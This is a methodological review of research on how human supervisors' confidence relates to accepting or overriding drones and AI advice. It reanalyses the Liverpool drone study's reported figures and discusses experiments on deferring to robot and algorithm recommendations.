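While participants were alert, cueing made no measurable difference to AUROC2, which was .75 with it and .74 without. Over the night, the figure with cueing fell to .71 and then .70. Participants still found about 78 per cent of the main targets in the final session, compared with about 79 per cent when alert. They also went on accepting roughly a quarter of the system's wrong cues and rejecting roughly a fifth of its right ones. But a change that would not have appeared in accuracy scores alone was that their confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46 out of 5, while their confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6.

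Average trust in the cueing system fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale over the same period, even as people became more confident in their mistaken detections.

The evidence for the drop in sensitivity is moderate. Smith and colleagues calculated that the data were about five times as likely under a difference in sensitivity between the alert session and the last one as under no difference. Each set of images contained only five main targets, so a typical participant's score in a session depended on about four correct detections. Objects that participants overlooked had no rating, so they could not count toward the score. Nobody worked without cueing when tired, so the study cannot show whether cueing contributed to the drop or limited it.

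AUROC2 still tends to be higher on easier tasks, because the evidence for a right answer is then clearer. Researchers who want to measure efficiency often use the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. Both quantities come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. d′ measures how well someone's choices distinguish the two. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would best explain the person's confidence ratings if those ratings drew on exactly the evidence behind the choices. A ratio below 1 means that the confidence ratings did not reflect all of that evidence. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance when people notice a mistake just after making it.

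The M-ratio would be a poor measure for the Liverpool flight. Ershadmanesh and colleagues explain that it works only if difficulty stays constant and comes out too high when difficulty varies. The Liverpool team varied the danger of the events to vary their difficulty.

Ershadmanesh and colleagues propose a measure to use instead when people learn a task as they go. Their participants, 54 after exclusions, chose repeatedly between two slot machines, and every 18 to 22 turns the better machine became the worse one. The researchers fitted one learning model to each person's choices and another to the same person's confidence ratings, then ran both models on new rounds of the game. The models based on choices picked the better machine 76 per cent of the time on average, and those based on confidence did so 71 per cent of the time. A person's efficiency is the confidence-based model's performance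 divided by the choice-based model's. As intended, this ratio showed no significant relation to how well people had actually played (r = −.07). However, the model reproduced people's play only roughly, since the players themselves picked the better machine 86 per cent of the time. The method also used 400 choices of the same kind per person in each condition, and a flight with 21 different events doesn't offer that kind of repetition.

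Their data also show a problem with scores that combine everything in one number. The quadratic scoring rule squares the difference between confidence and correctness on each decision and adds up the results. In the slot machine task, this score correlated at .77 with people's average confidence, so much of what looked like good self-knowledge was a habit of giving high ratings in a game that people usually got right.

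### Were the gamers least overconfident?

Wheatcroft and colleagues concluded from the correlations that video game players were the group least likely to be overconfident, and that employers could consider them as drone supervisors.

| Average correlation | All 21 events | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | .23 | .34 | .19 | −.10 |
| Gamers | .30 | .21 | .22 | .27 |
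| Private pilots | .34 | .48 | .24 | .09 |
| Professional pilots | .26 | .57 | .27 | .04 |

The gamers' figures stay level as danger rises, while the other three groups' figures fall to around zero. This pattern would matter if it were real, because dangerous situations are where a supervisor most needs to know when to doubt a decision.

But the test for such a pattern, the interaction between group and danger, was not significant (F(6, 112) = 1.33, p = .249). If danger affected every group's correlations in the same way, differences at least this large would still turn up about a quarter of the time. The groups were small, so the test could have missed a real difference.

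The biggest gap in correlation at high danger, between gamers and controls, is .37, or about 2.3 standard errors. The researchers did not predict this comparison in advance, and four groups allow six comparisons at each danger level, so the gap is weaker evidence than a single planned comparison would be. The same method counts against the gamers at low danger, where they had the lowest correlation and trailed the professionals by .36, about 2.1 standard errors. The gamers' correlation held steady partly because it started low. Over all 21 events, private pilots had the highest correlation, and the four groups did not differ significantly.

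A more basic problem is that a correlation does not measure overconfidence, as Ben's case shows. Wheatcroft and colleagues conflate the two when they write that confidence amounts to overconfidence if it is not properly correlated with accuracy. Measuring overconfidence in the ordinary sense requires comparing how sure people were with how often they were right. The article does not make that comparison, but its tables allow it. The figures below are calculated from the published group averages, with each gap calculated before rounding.

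| | Mean confidence, all events | Share right, all events | Gap in points | Mean confidence, high danger | Share right, high danger | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 7.01 | 64% | +6 | 6.71 | 59% | +8 |
| Gamers | 8.22 | 70% | +12 | 7.77 | 59% | +19 |
| Private pilots | 7.59 | 72% | +3 | 7.26 | 62% | +11 |
| Professional pilots | 8.59 | 75% | +11 | 8.18 | 67% | +15 |

The gamers have the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in both halves of the table. At high danger, they and the controls both averaged 4.13 right out of seven, but the gamers' confidence ratings added up to 54.40 and the controls' to 47.00.

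The size of each gap depends on the choice to divide the ratings by 10. If a rating of 1 instead counts as zero confidence and 10 as certainty, the gaps over all events shrink to about 10 points for gamers and professionals, 3 for controls and 1 for private pilots. Gamers are more overconfident than private pilots under any conversion that keeps the ratings evenly spaced, because they were more confident and right slightly less often. The same is true of gamers compared with controls at high danger.

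These differences could also be due to chance. The gamers were more confident than the private pilots by about 1.7 standard errors, and more confident than the controls at high danger by about 1.9. The tables therefore don't establish that gamers are especially overconfident, but they do remove the reason for calling gamers the least overconfident group.

The results still support a more modest case for gamers. They got 14.8 of the 21 decisions right on average, against 15.2 for private pilots, 15.7 for professionals and 13.5 for controls, and the groups did not differ significantly. (The article reports an F value of 1.14 for this test, which does not match its p value of .240. Recalculating F from the group averages gives about 1.44, which matches.) Gamers did nearly as well as professional pilots on this task, though this does not show that the two groups are equally good.

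The groups differed most clearly in confidence, with professionals and gamers both giving significantly higher ratings than controls. Wheatcroft and colleagues attribute this to experience and training, including simulated experience. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, so experience may raise confidence more than accuracy.

### Personality and self-assessment

The Liverpool participants also filled in questionnaires on personality, decision style and tolerance of ambiguity. Those who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and negative emotion, were less confident (r = −.415), and those who scored higher on conscientiousness were more confident (r = .374). Participants who scored higher on intolerance of ambiguity had lower confidence-accuracy correlations (r = −.300).

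Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest selecting operators with these traits, but no questionnaire score was significantly related to accuracy. On this evidence, choosing people low in neuroticism would produce a more confident team that made just as many mistakes. Nine questionnaire scores and three outcomes gave 27 correlations to test, and one or two would probably pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Only the neuroticism correlation remains significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. It may partly reflect occupation, since the professional pilots were the least neurotic and most confident group. The ambiguity result is weaker still, because it relies on individual correlation scores that are mostly noise.

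Confidence in a single decision is one form of self-assessment. *Modeling operator self-assessment in human-autonomy teaming settings* (Cummings, Li and Zhu, 2022) models how operators assess themselves when they work with autonomous systems. Operators can also assess their performance over a whole session. A supervisor might say after the flight, "I think I got about 15 of those 21 decisions right", and be exactly correct without being able to name one of the six mistakes.

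## Comparing confidence in accepted and overridden decisions

If supervisors have automation bias, they should be more confident when they accept the drone's decisions. If people take over when they believe in their own ability, they may be more confident when they override them. In the Liverpool study, Wheatcroft and colleagues report a mean confidence of 38.34 for automated decisions, which they describe as choices to leave the drone to its software, and 16.34 for manual ones. A paired t-test, which compares each person's two scores, gave t(59) = −35.36, p < .001. The researchers took the difference as some support for automation bias.

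The gap almost certainly arises because the researchers added up ratings over different numbers of events. Dividing each score by the likely number of events removes the gap, and reverses it at low danger.

### The case for automation bias

The published result is persuasive at face value. The test compares each participant's ratings with their own, so a person who rates everything highly cannot produce the gap. All four groups show the gap at both danger levels in this analysis, which leaves out medium danger. Even professional pilots, who have the best reason to trust their own flying, scored 43.60 for automated decisions and 19.20 for manual ones at low danger.

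Fear of flying badly cannot explain the low manual scores either, because nobody had to fly the aircraft after choosing manual control. In the seven high-danger decisions, participants' automated score was still 37.50, although they got only 4.32 right on average. Automation bias would explain this pattern, since people would feel sure when they went along with the drone and much less sure when they relied on their own reading of the displays.

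Wheatcroft and colleagues make the claim cautiously and note that it contrasts with earlier research in which people preferred manual control. They do not report accuracy separately for automated and manual decisions, so even a real difference in confidence could have reflected well-founded confidence in good software.

### Totals over unequal numbers of events

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 10, so 38.34 must be a total rather than an average. The article also gives each group's total confidence over the seven events at each danger level, and the manual and automated scores add up to those totals in almost every case.

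| | Low danger: manual + automated | Low danger: all seven events | High danger: manual + automated | High danger: all seven events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 14.33 + 34.60 = 48.93 | 48.93 | 12.07 + 34.93 = 47.00 | 47.00 |
| Gamers | 18.47 + 40.40 = 58.87 | 59.53 | 15.60 + 38.80 = 54.40 | 54.40 |
| Private pilots | 16.80 + 38.13 = 54.93 | 54.93 | 14.40 + 36.40 = 50.80 | 50.80 |
| Professional pilots | 19.20 + 43.60 = 62.80 | 62.80 | 17.40 + 39.87 = 57.27 | 57.27 |

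The only mismatch is 0.66 points per person, for gamers at low danger. Across 15 gamers, that adds up to about 10 points, the same difference a single missing rating of 10 would make.

So each of the seven events counted toward either the manual score or the automated one. Each event allows at most 10 points. The professional pilots' automated score at low danger was 43.60, so it must cover at least five events. Their manual score was 19.20, so it must cover at least two. The split is therefore five events in the automated score and two in the manual score.

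This argument assumes that the split was the same for every professional. If it varied, the group's average must still lie between 4.36 and 5.08 automated events. But the standard deviation of the manual scores was only 1.15. A professional with a single manual event would have scored 10 at most, which alone would have raised the standard deviation to about 2.5. Someone with three manual events would have needed unusually low ratings to score so close to the others.

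At high danger, the professionals' average automated score was 39.87, just below the 40-point maximum for four events. An average that close to the maximum leaves almost no room for variation, yet the standard deviation was 8.00, so some professionals must have had more than four automated events at this level too. Their manual score of 17.40 again requires at least two manual events. The simplest split that fits both danger levels is five automated events and two manual ones.

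Dividing the automated scores by five and the manual scores by two gives the average rating per event.

| | Low danger: automated | Low danger: manual | High danger: automated | High danger: manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 6.92 | 7.17 | 6.99 | 6.03 |
| Gamers | 8.08 | 9.23 | 7.76 | 7.80 |
| Private pilots | 7.63 | 8.40 | 7.28 | 7.20 |
| Professional pilots | 8.72 | 9.60 | 7.97 | 8.70 |
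| **Everyone** | **7.84** | **8.60** | **7.50** | **7.43** |

At low danger, all four groups were more confident at the manual events. At high danger, the overall averages were nearly equal, though controls were more confident at the automated events and professionals at the manual ones. Flying experience might explain this difference, but each figure comes from 15 people, and the manual figures cover only two events.

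The large t value is not evidence against equal confidence in the two kinds of decision. If 60 people rated every event close to 8, their totals would be about 40 for automated decisions and 16 for manual ones. The difference would vary little from person to person, so a t-test would show a highly significant result. Equal confidence would make the automated total 2.5 times the manual one, and the published ratio is 2.35.

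The published statistics even allow a rough repeat of the test on the per-event ratings. At low danger, the two totals differ by 21.98 on average and t is 31.40, ignoring its sign. The standard deviation of the individual differences is therefore

21.98 × √60 / 31.40 = 5.42

The totals themselves have standard deviations of 7.15 and 3.06, so their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

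(7.15² + 3.06² − 5.42²) / 2 ≈ 15.5

After dividing one total by five and the other by two, the variance of the difference is

7.15²/25 + 3.06²/4 − 2 × 15.5/10 ≈ 1.28

The 0.76-point advantage for manual events then gives t(59) ≈ 5.2. At high danger, the same steps give a 0.07-point advantage for automated events and t(59) ≈ 0.3.

Comparisons between groups within one column still hold, because dividing every score by the same number does not change the test result. Professionals were still significantly more confident than controls in manual events at both danger levels and in automated events at low danger.

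### How far to trust the reconstruction

The per-event figures are reconstructed from published averages, and the raw data could refute them. A conclusive check would need the option each participant chose at each event, the rating they gave, and the score that rating went into. If the number of events in each score differed between participants, the averages above would be wrong.

Part of the argument holds whatever the exact split. The two kinds of event cannot have been equally common, because the automated ratings at low danger would then average 11.2 on a scale that ends at 10. A split of four and three among the controls, for example, is harder to exclude. It would put their low-danger averages at 8.65 for automated events and 4.78 for manual ones. But everyone watched the same flight, and nothing in the article suggests that the researchers scored the controls differently.

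The accepted manuscript by Wheatcroft and colleagues contains the same figures as the published article, so a typesetting error is not the cause. Both versions also contain another slip, which does not affect the conclusion. The overall automated score is the average of the low-danger and high-danger scores, but the same average for the manual scores is 16.04, not the reported 16.34.

The publisher's page for the article by Wheatcroft and her colleagues shows no correction notice. The original reading has reached pilots through the trade press. *Do gamers make better drone pilots?* (General Aviation News, 2017) reported that confidence was lower when the pilot chose to intervene.

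### Kinds of event, or people's choices?

The article describes the scores as participants' confidence in what they chose. If every participant took over from the drone the same number of times, however, they may not have been choosing freely, because that number would vary from person to person if they were.

If each professional had a two-in-seven chance of choosing manual control at each low-danger event, the number of manual choices per person would have a standard deviation of about 1.2. Each choice adds nearly 10 points, so the manual scores would have a standard deviation of more than 11, about ten times the published figure. Professionals would vary less if some events were obvious, but they did not all answer alike, since the number they got right at low danger had a standard deviation of 1.13.

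The degrees of freedom in the tests also imply that all 60 participants had a manual score at both danger levels. But with the same two-in-seven chance, about six of them would never have chosen manual control at a given level, and so would have no manual score for it. Participants also had three options at every event, but all the ratings went into only two scores.

Most likely, the researchers sorted the events in advance, labelling five at each level automated and two manual, perhaps according to the experts' answers. The manual score would then be everyone's confidence at the two manual events, including people who didn't override the drone. In that case, the scores don't compare people who accepted the drone's decisions with people who overrode them, even after dividing by the number of events.

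If the sorting did follow the experts' answers, someone who always accepted would have got five of the seven decisions right at each danger level. Participants who studied the displays averaged 5.10 correct decisions at low danger and 4.32 at high danger.

Sorting by event also changes what the recalculated t value of 5.2 means. It suggests that another 60 people would also feel surer at these two manual events than at the five automated ones. It doesn't tell us about other situations that call for manual control. If average confidence varies from event to event with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between an average of two events and an average of five has a standard error of

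√(1/2 + 1/5) ≈ 0.84

That is larger than the 0.76-point advantage itself. A different pair of manual events could easily have reversed the result.

### The selection problem

A study that records every choice and reports average confidence ratings still faces a selection problem, because operators decide when to override. The decisions they accept and the ones they override may differ in difficulty, and difficulty affects confidence.

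In an invented case, 60 supervisors each respond to two events. They all rate their confidence at 9 for the clear event and 5 for the unclear one, whether they accept or override the drone.

| | Supervisors who accept | Supervisors who override | Rating given by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear event | 50 | 10 | 9 |
| Unclear event | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| **Average rating** | **7.9** | **5.8** | |

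Accepted decisions get ratings about two points higher, although accepting makes nobody surer. Most of the accepted decisions simply come from the clear event.

Selection can also have the opposite effect, as studies of AI advice show. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, rated their confidence on a five-point scale and then saw an AI system's answer. The researchers analysed 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the two answers differed. Participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time when their initial confidence was at the lowest level and 35.9 per cent when it was at the highest. The odds of adopting it fell by about 42 per cent with each extra point of confidence. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) reports the same tendency.

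In such a study, people who reject the machine's answer were mostly sure before they saw it, so their confidence when overriding will look high even if overriding itself does not raise it. The direction of this bias depends on the task. A drone supervisor usually watches the software act first and may step in only when instrument readings conflict, so the overrides could instead be the cases where the supervisor is less sure.

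The AI's accuracy and certainty also complicate the comparison. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were more confident when the AI's advice was right than when it was wrong. Their confidence was also higher when the AI's certainty was high, by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. If operators mainly accept actions that are right or that the AI is certain about, they will report higher confidence in accepted decisions for that reason alone.

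Differences between people, as well as between events, can affect the comparison. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 16 participants reviewed AI advice. When the advice came without explanations, the more confident participants accepted fewer items (ρ = −.669). This strong correlation comes from very few people, but it illustrates a problem with pooling everyone's decisions. If habitually confident people override more often, the overrides will have high confidence ratings even if no individual feels surer when overriding.

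### Averages and models

The first fix is to report the average confidence rating per decision and the number of decisions behind it. Researchers can then compare each person's average for accepted decisions with their average for overridden ones, which removes differences in how generously people use the scale. People who never override have no average for overrides, and leaving them out removes the supervisors most inclined to accept, so researchers should report how many there were.

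Averages do nothing about differences between events. For that, a researcher can model all the ratings at once:

rating = μ + β × override + γ × right + person + event + error

The variable "override" is 1 if the person overrode the drone at this event and 0 if they accepted its decision, and "right" is 1 if the person's decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. The person term accounts for a habit of giving high or low ratings, and the event term accounts for how clear the situation was for everybody. β is then the difference in confidence between overriding and accepting, for the same person facing the same event. In the invented case above, the model would correctly estimate β as zero.

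Only events at which some people accept the drone's decision and others override it provide information about β. A pilot study can help to find such events.

The term for being right is necessary because, if operators can only accept or override, one choice is right at each event and the other is wrong. Comparing acceptors with overriders at a single event therefore also compares people who were right with people who were wrong. Suppose everyone rates right decisions at 8 and wrong ones at 7, whether they accept or override, and half the participants accept at each event. If accepting is right at five events and overriding at two, accepted decisions average 7.71 and overridden ones 7.29, only because accepting was right more often.

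The Liverpool experiment collected up to 1,260 ratings from 60 participants across 21 events, enough for a useful analysis of this kind. But the researchers would need each person's choices, not just the two totals.

Even this model cannot remove all selection, because its event term treats each event as equally hard for every supervisor. A supervisor who recognises the signs of a failed airspeed sensor may override with complete confidence, while another accepts because they have no better idea. Researchers would account for part of this difference if they asked supervisors how sure they were of their own reading of the instruments before showing them the drone's action, and added that rating to the model.

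Control room staff can use the plain averages to choose which decisions a colleague should recheck, because it doesn't matter there why overrides get lower ratings. But researchers need the fuller analysis to claim that accepting a machine's action makes people overconfident.

### Assigning control

The most direct way to stop people from choosing when to take over is to assign takeovers at random. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) did this in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, using a simple task in a Paris laboratory. They analysed results from 34 of the 40 people they recruited, excluding six whose estimates of short time intervals, used for a separate measure, bore too little relation to the actual intervals.

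Participants saw a cloud of moving dots for 0.8 seconds. Some dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved incoherently, and participants had to press an arrow key to avoid the cloud. Each person did 432 trials over two sessions. In half of them, a message read "You choose" and the participant picked the direction. In the other half, it read "The system chooses" and the participant had to press the arrow the computer had picked. The two kinds of trial came in random order.

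After each response, participants rated from 1 to 8 how confident they were that the cloud had been avoided, and then learned whether it had. Confidence averaged 5.87 on free trials and 5.41 on forced ones. Participants could not keep the easy trials for themselves, so selection by difficulty cannot explain the difference. The published Liverpool result went in the opposite direction.

The gap in confidence between free and forced trials narrowed as the system became more reliable. On average, the system performed worse than the participants at its lowest level of reliability, about as well at the middle level and better at the highest. Confidence on forced trials rose from 4.98 to 5.43 to 5.80 across these levels, while confidence on free trials changed little. At the highest level, the two no longer differed significantly.

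The comparison is fairest at the middle reliability level, where the person and the system were about equally accurate. Participants were still more confident in their own choices, at 5.80 against 5.43. With the most reliable system, they were no more confident in the computer's choices than in their own, although the computer did better. These results suggest that participants, if anything, had too little confidence in the system.

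But a forced trial isn't the same as accepting the system's decision. People rated their own performance on free trials and the system's on forced trials, so the question changed along with who was in control. Nobody had decided to leave the system alone on a forced trial or had to reject an action already under way on a free one. The experiment shows that people can be surer of choices they make than of choices imposed on them, but not that supervisors are surer when they override.

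The same data indicate how serious the selection problem can be. Average confidence was 6.25 on easy trials and 5.03 on hard ones, a difference of 1.22 points, compared with 0.46 between free and forced trials. If participants had been able to choose, and the share of hard trials had been 38 percentage points higher in one set of decisions than in the other, difficulty alone would have produced a gap as large as the 0.46 points that Vantrepotte and colleagues found.

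A drone experiment could randomly assign the drone's behaviour and let the supervisor choose whether to accept or override it. Each event would have two versions with the same instrument readings, one in which the drone does what the experts recommend and one in which it does something they would reject. In the unexpected descent with a failed airspeed sensor, half the participants would see the drone hold its altitude, where accepting is right, and half would see it lower its nose, where overriding is right. The researcher could then compare the confidence of people who were right to accept with that of people who were right to override, when both groups had read the same faulty instrument.

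## How a machine's agreement or disagreement changes confidence

A supervisor who overrides a drone and rates their confidence in that decision at 6 out of 10 may have been equally confident before the drone acted, or may have started at 8 and lost confidence on seeing the drone do something else. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a single rating after the choice, even if the experimenter assigned the drone's behaviour at random. They have to ask for a confidence rating both before and after the drone acts.

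### Asking before and after

In an answer-first design, participants answer on their own and rate their confidence. They then see the machine's answer, keep or change their own answer, and rate their confidence again. The machine's answer cannot have influenced the first rating, so the difference between the ratings shows how confidence changed after the advice.

Suppose one supervisor starts with a confidence rating of 8, sees the drone disagree, overrides it and ends at 6. Another starts at 4, sees the drone agree and also ends at 6. Their final ratings match, although the drone's answer lowered the first supervisor's confidence and raised the second's.

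Some movement is reasonable. Let p be the probability that a person's first answer is right, and a the probability that the machine's answer is right. If only two answers are possible, and the person and the machine make mistakes independently, the probability that the first answer is right becomes

after agreement: pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

after disagreement: p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a)

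Someone who is 90 per cent sure at first should end up as follows.

| Machine's accuracy | Sureness after agreement | Sureness after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 90% | 90% |
| 70% | 95% | 79% |
| 80% | 97% | 69% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |

A supervisor who thinks the machine is right 70 per cent of the time should still override it, but with less confidence than before. The same arithmetic applies to a human colleague who is right as often.

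The assumption that mistakes are independent often fails in flight. If the supervisor uses the airspeed display to judge that a descent is sound, and the software is descending because of the same airspeed sensor, their agreement is weak evidence that the descent is sound, because a faulty sensor would lead both to the same mistake.

### Random advice about targets

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used an answer-first design with a simulated armed drone. The drone flew itself to 12 destinations. At each one, participants saw eight aerial images of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

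Participants gave an initial answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then received a robot's answer, answered again, and rated their confidence again. Finally, they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could process images like those in the task but could make mistakes. It agreed with them on half of the trials, regardless of whether they were right. Participants did not find out during the task which answers were correct.

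In the laboratory experiment, 135 undergraduates worked with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the online experiment, 423 American adults worked with one of three virtual robots, which varied in how human they looked and behaved.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
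| Answers kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Average first confidence, all trials | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Kept answer after agreement: change in confidence | +16.0 | +16.1 |
| Kept answer after disagreement: first confidence | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| Kept answer after disagreement: change in confidence | −9.5 | −8.4 |
| Changed answer after disagreement: first confidence | 48.9 | 50.0 |
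| Changed answer after disagreement: final confidence | 48.4 | 54.0 |

Giving way to the robot lowered accuracy because a robot that disagrees at random with someone who is right 72 per cent of the time is wrong in 72 per cent of the disagreements. Almost nobody changed their answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy over the whole task fell by only about half as much as the table suggests, roughly 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

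The published online accuracy figure, 41.3 per cent of final answers right after a disagreement, is hard to explain. If people had changed right and wrong first answers equally often, it would have been about 45 per cent. Holbrook and colleagues report that people changed wrong answers more often, which should have made it higher still. First answers may have been unusually accurate on those trials, but the article doesn't say so.

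Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust, and note that participants deferred to a robot that had admitted it could be wrong. But participants had little chance of discovering how bad the advice was. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time would agree with a robot that is right 80 per cent of the time on seven or eight of 12 trials. Participants and the robot agreed on six, a difference few people would notice. Online participants also rated the robot's ability higher than their own, at 3.78 against 2.85 out of 5. If they believed that, changing their answer was sensible, and their mistake was to rate the robot so highly without having seen its record.

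In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent gained more confidence when it agreed with them. In the laboratory, they also lost more confidence when they kept their decision despite its disagreement, but this relationship was not significant in the online experiment. Participants rated the robot after the task, so some may have rated it as intelligent because they had followed it.

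The robot commented again before participants decided whether to fire or withdraw. After a disagreement, their decisions went against their own first identification in 61.9 per cent of laboratory cases and 66.7 per cent of online cases. They were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified civilians rather than enemies.

### What the final rating alone would show

The laboratory figures show how large the selection problem can be. After a disagreement, people who kept their own answer averaged about 56.5 in confidence (66.0 − 9.5), while those who adopted the robot's answer averaged 48.4. But those who kept their answer had been 17 points more confident before the robot answered, and the disagreement narrowed the gap to 8 points.

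Comparisons of accepted and overridden decisions usually include agreements too, because a supervisor who already thinks the drone should descend will accept the descent. Counting these agreements changes the result again. The averages below combine the published rates and ratings, assuming that initial confidence was average in trials where the robot went on to agree.

| | First confidence | Final confidence |
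|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: ended with the robot's answer | 53 | 63 |
| Laboratory: ended with the opposite answer | 66 | 56 |
| Online: ended with the robot's answer | 54 | 65 |
| Online: ended with the opposite answer | 67 | 59 |

People who went against the robot were about 13 points more confident than the rest before its advice, but about 6 points less confident afterwards, so the final ratings alone resemble the published Liverpool result. In most of the acceptances here, the person already held the robot's answer, and agreement made them more confident.

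The drop of 8 to 10 points among people who kept their first answer is an imperfect measure of the effect of disagreement. Some high first ratings are high by chance and would drift down when people were asked again, even without advice, which exaggerates the drop. But the people who lost the most confidence in their first answer presumably changed it, so the figure leaves them out. The experiments had no trials in which people answered twice without advice. Comparing agreement with disagreement at the same level of first confidence would account for the drift, and anyone could do this with the data Holbrook and colleagues have published.

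### From a flash of images to a flight

The image task tests memory for an arbitrary symbol. Participants can't check the images once they have gone, so a participant who doubts the first answer can only guess again or follow the robot. By contrast, a drone supervisor who disagrees with the software can reread the altimeter, compare it with the map or call air traffic control. Disagreement in flight may therefore lead the supervisor to check, and confidence then depends on what the supervisor finds.

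Holbrook and colleagues also adjusted the task's difficulty in pilot tests so that participants would feel neither very sure nor completely lost. That was a good way to make advice matter, but the 58 and 67 per cent reversal rates therefore partly reflect the chosen difficulty. The researchers say the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and recommend testing people with relevant expertise.

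Another difference is that the robot contradicted people on every second trial, whereas a supervisor may watch a good autopilot for hours without objecting to anything. The supervisor could take a rare disagreement more seriously because the software has usually been right, or could dismiss it as a glitch.

Finally, a drone normally acts before the supervisor has committed to an answer. Researchers could adapt the design by stopping the recording just before the drone responds. In the unexpected descent, they would show the instruments, ask what the aircraft should do and how sure the supervisor is, and then reveal that the drone is lowering its nose. But this would make everyone look at the evidence first, which supervisors with automation bias fail to do, and stating an answer might make people more reluctant to abandon it. The experiment would therefore measure well how confidence responds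 to a second opinion, but it could miss supervisors who never form their own opinion.

Confidence probably changes in the same direction when people supervise flights, because it would be odd for agreement to make them less sure, but the size of the changes may differ.

### Practice scores and switching

In both of Holbrook's experiments, people were more likely to give way to the machine when their initial confidence was low. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found the same pattern when an AI answered questions. A person's general self-confidence might matter too. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries.

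Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first did five practice rounds without time pressure and learned after each whether they had been right. In ten further rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft. After their first answer, most saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. The researchers described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They also randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

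Horowitz and Kahn measured self-confidence by the number of practice questions people answered correctly, without asking anyone how confident they felt. The average score was 2.65 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.21. Guessing alone would produce an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12, so high scorers were mostly lucky. This flaw is less serious in a measure of confidence than in a test of skill, because lucky people also saw themselves getting answers right.

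Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of all rounds with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed with them. Because the advice was right at random about half the time, it should have contradicted respondents in about half of the rounds, whatever their skill. If nobody changed an answer after agreement, the rate after disagreement was about 46 per cent, which is closer to Holbrook's figures than 23 per cent is, but still lower.

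When the advice came from an AI, people who got every practice question wrong switched their answers a little over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect score. The perfect scorers also distinguished more between algorithms, switching about 20 per cent of the time for the thoroughly tested one and 16 per cent for the one still in training. Practice scores made no difference to how often people followed a well-trained human analyst, which was about 24 per cent of the time.

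People with some experience of AI were more likely to switch after its advice than people with the least or the most. The researchers combined familiarity with AI, experience of using it and results from a short knowledge quiz into one index. The estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On this account, complete novices are wary of AI, people with some background rely on it too much, and people with the most background judge it better.

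The curve shows how often people switched, not how often they were wrong to rely on the AI. Half of the advice was correct, so a switch could be an improvement. The analysis of people with low practice scores is better evidence because it compares switches from wrong to right with switches from right to wrong. The share of good switches rose from about 50 per cent among those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. The estimates near the top of the AI background index are less certain than those in the middle because few respondents scored that high.

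### How sure the machine seems

An adviser who seems certain should be harder to contradict than one who seems to be guessing. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) investigated how confident people think a machine is when it doesn't rate its own confidence.

In most of the seven experiments, participants watched another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then estimated the agent's confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as either a person or a machine but generated its accuracy and response times in the same way for both. The 113 participants in the first experiment estimated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7. The gap was 12 points when both agents responded with machine-like speed, 9 when the machine was a computer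 algorithm with no picture, and 4 when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. There was no significant overall gap when the task was to recognise emotions in faces.

Belief in the machine's accuracy explains at least part of this. In another experiment, participants first watched one algorithm get 79 per cent of its answers right and another 54 per cent. The algorithms then performed equally well, but participants rated the one with the better record 3.8 points more confident. People also took fast responses as a sign of confidence. A drone that changes course instantly may therefore seem more confident than one that takes a few seconds, even if the delay has nothing to do with uncertainty.

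Only one of the experiments tested advice. Its 52 participants chose an image, saw the choice of another participant or an algorithm, and could then change their own. Overall, they changed it in 29.5 per cent of disagreements, and Colombatto and Fleming report that they did so more often when the differing choice was the algorithm's than when it was another participant's.

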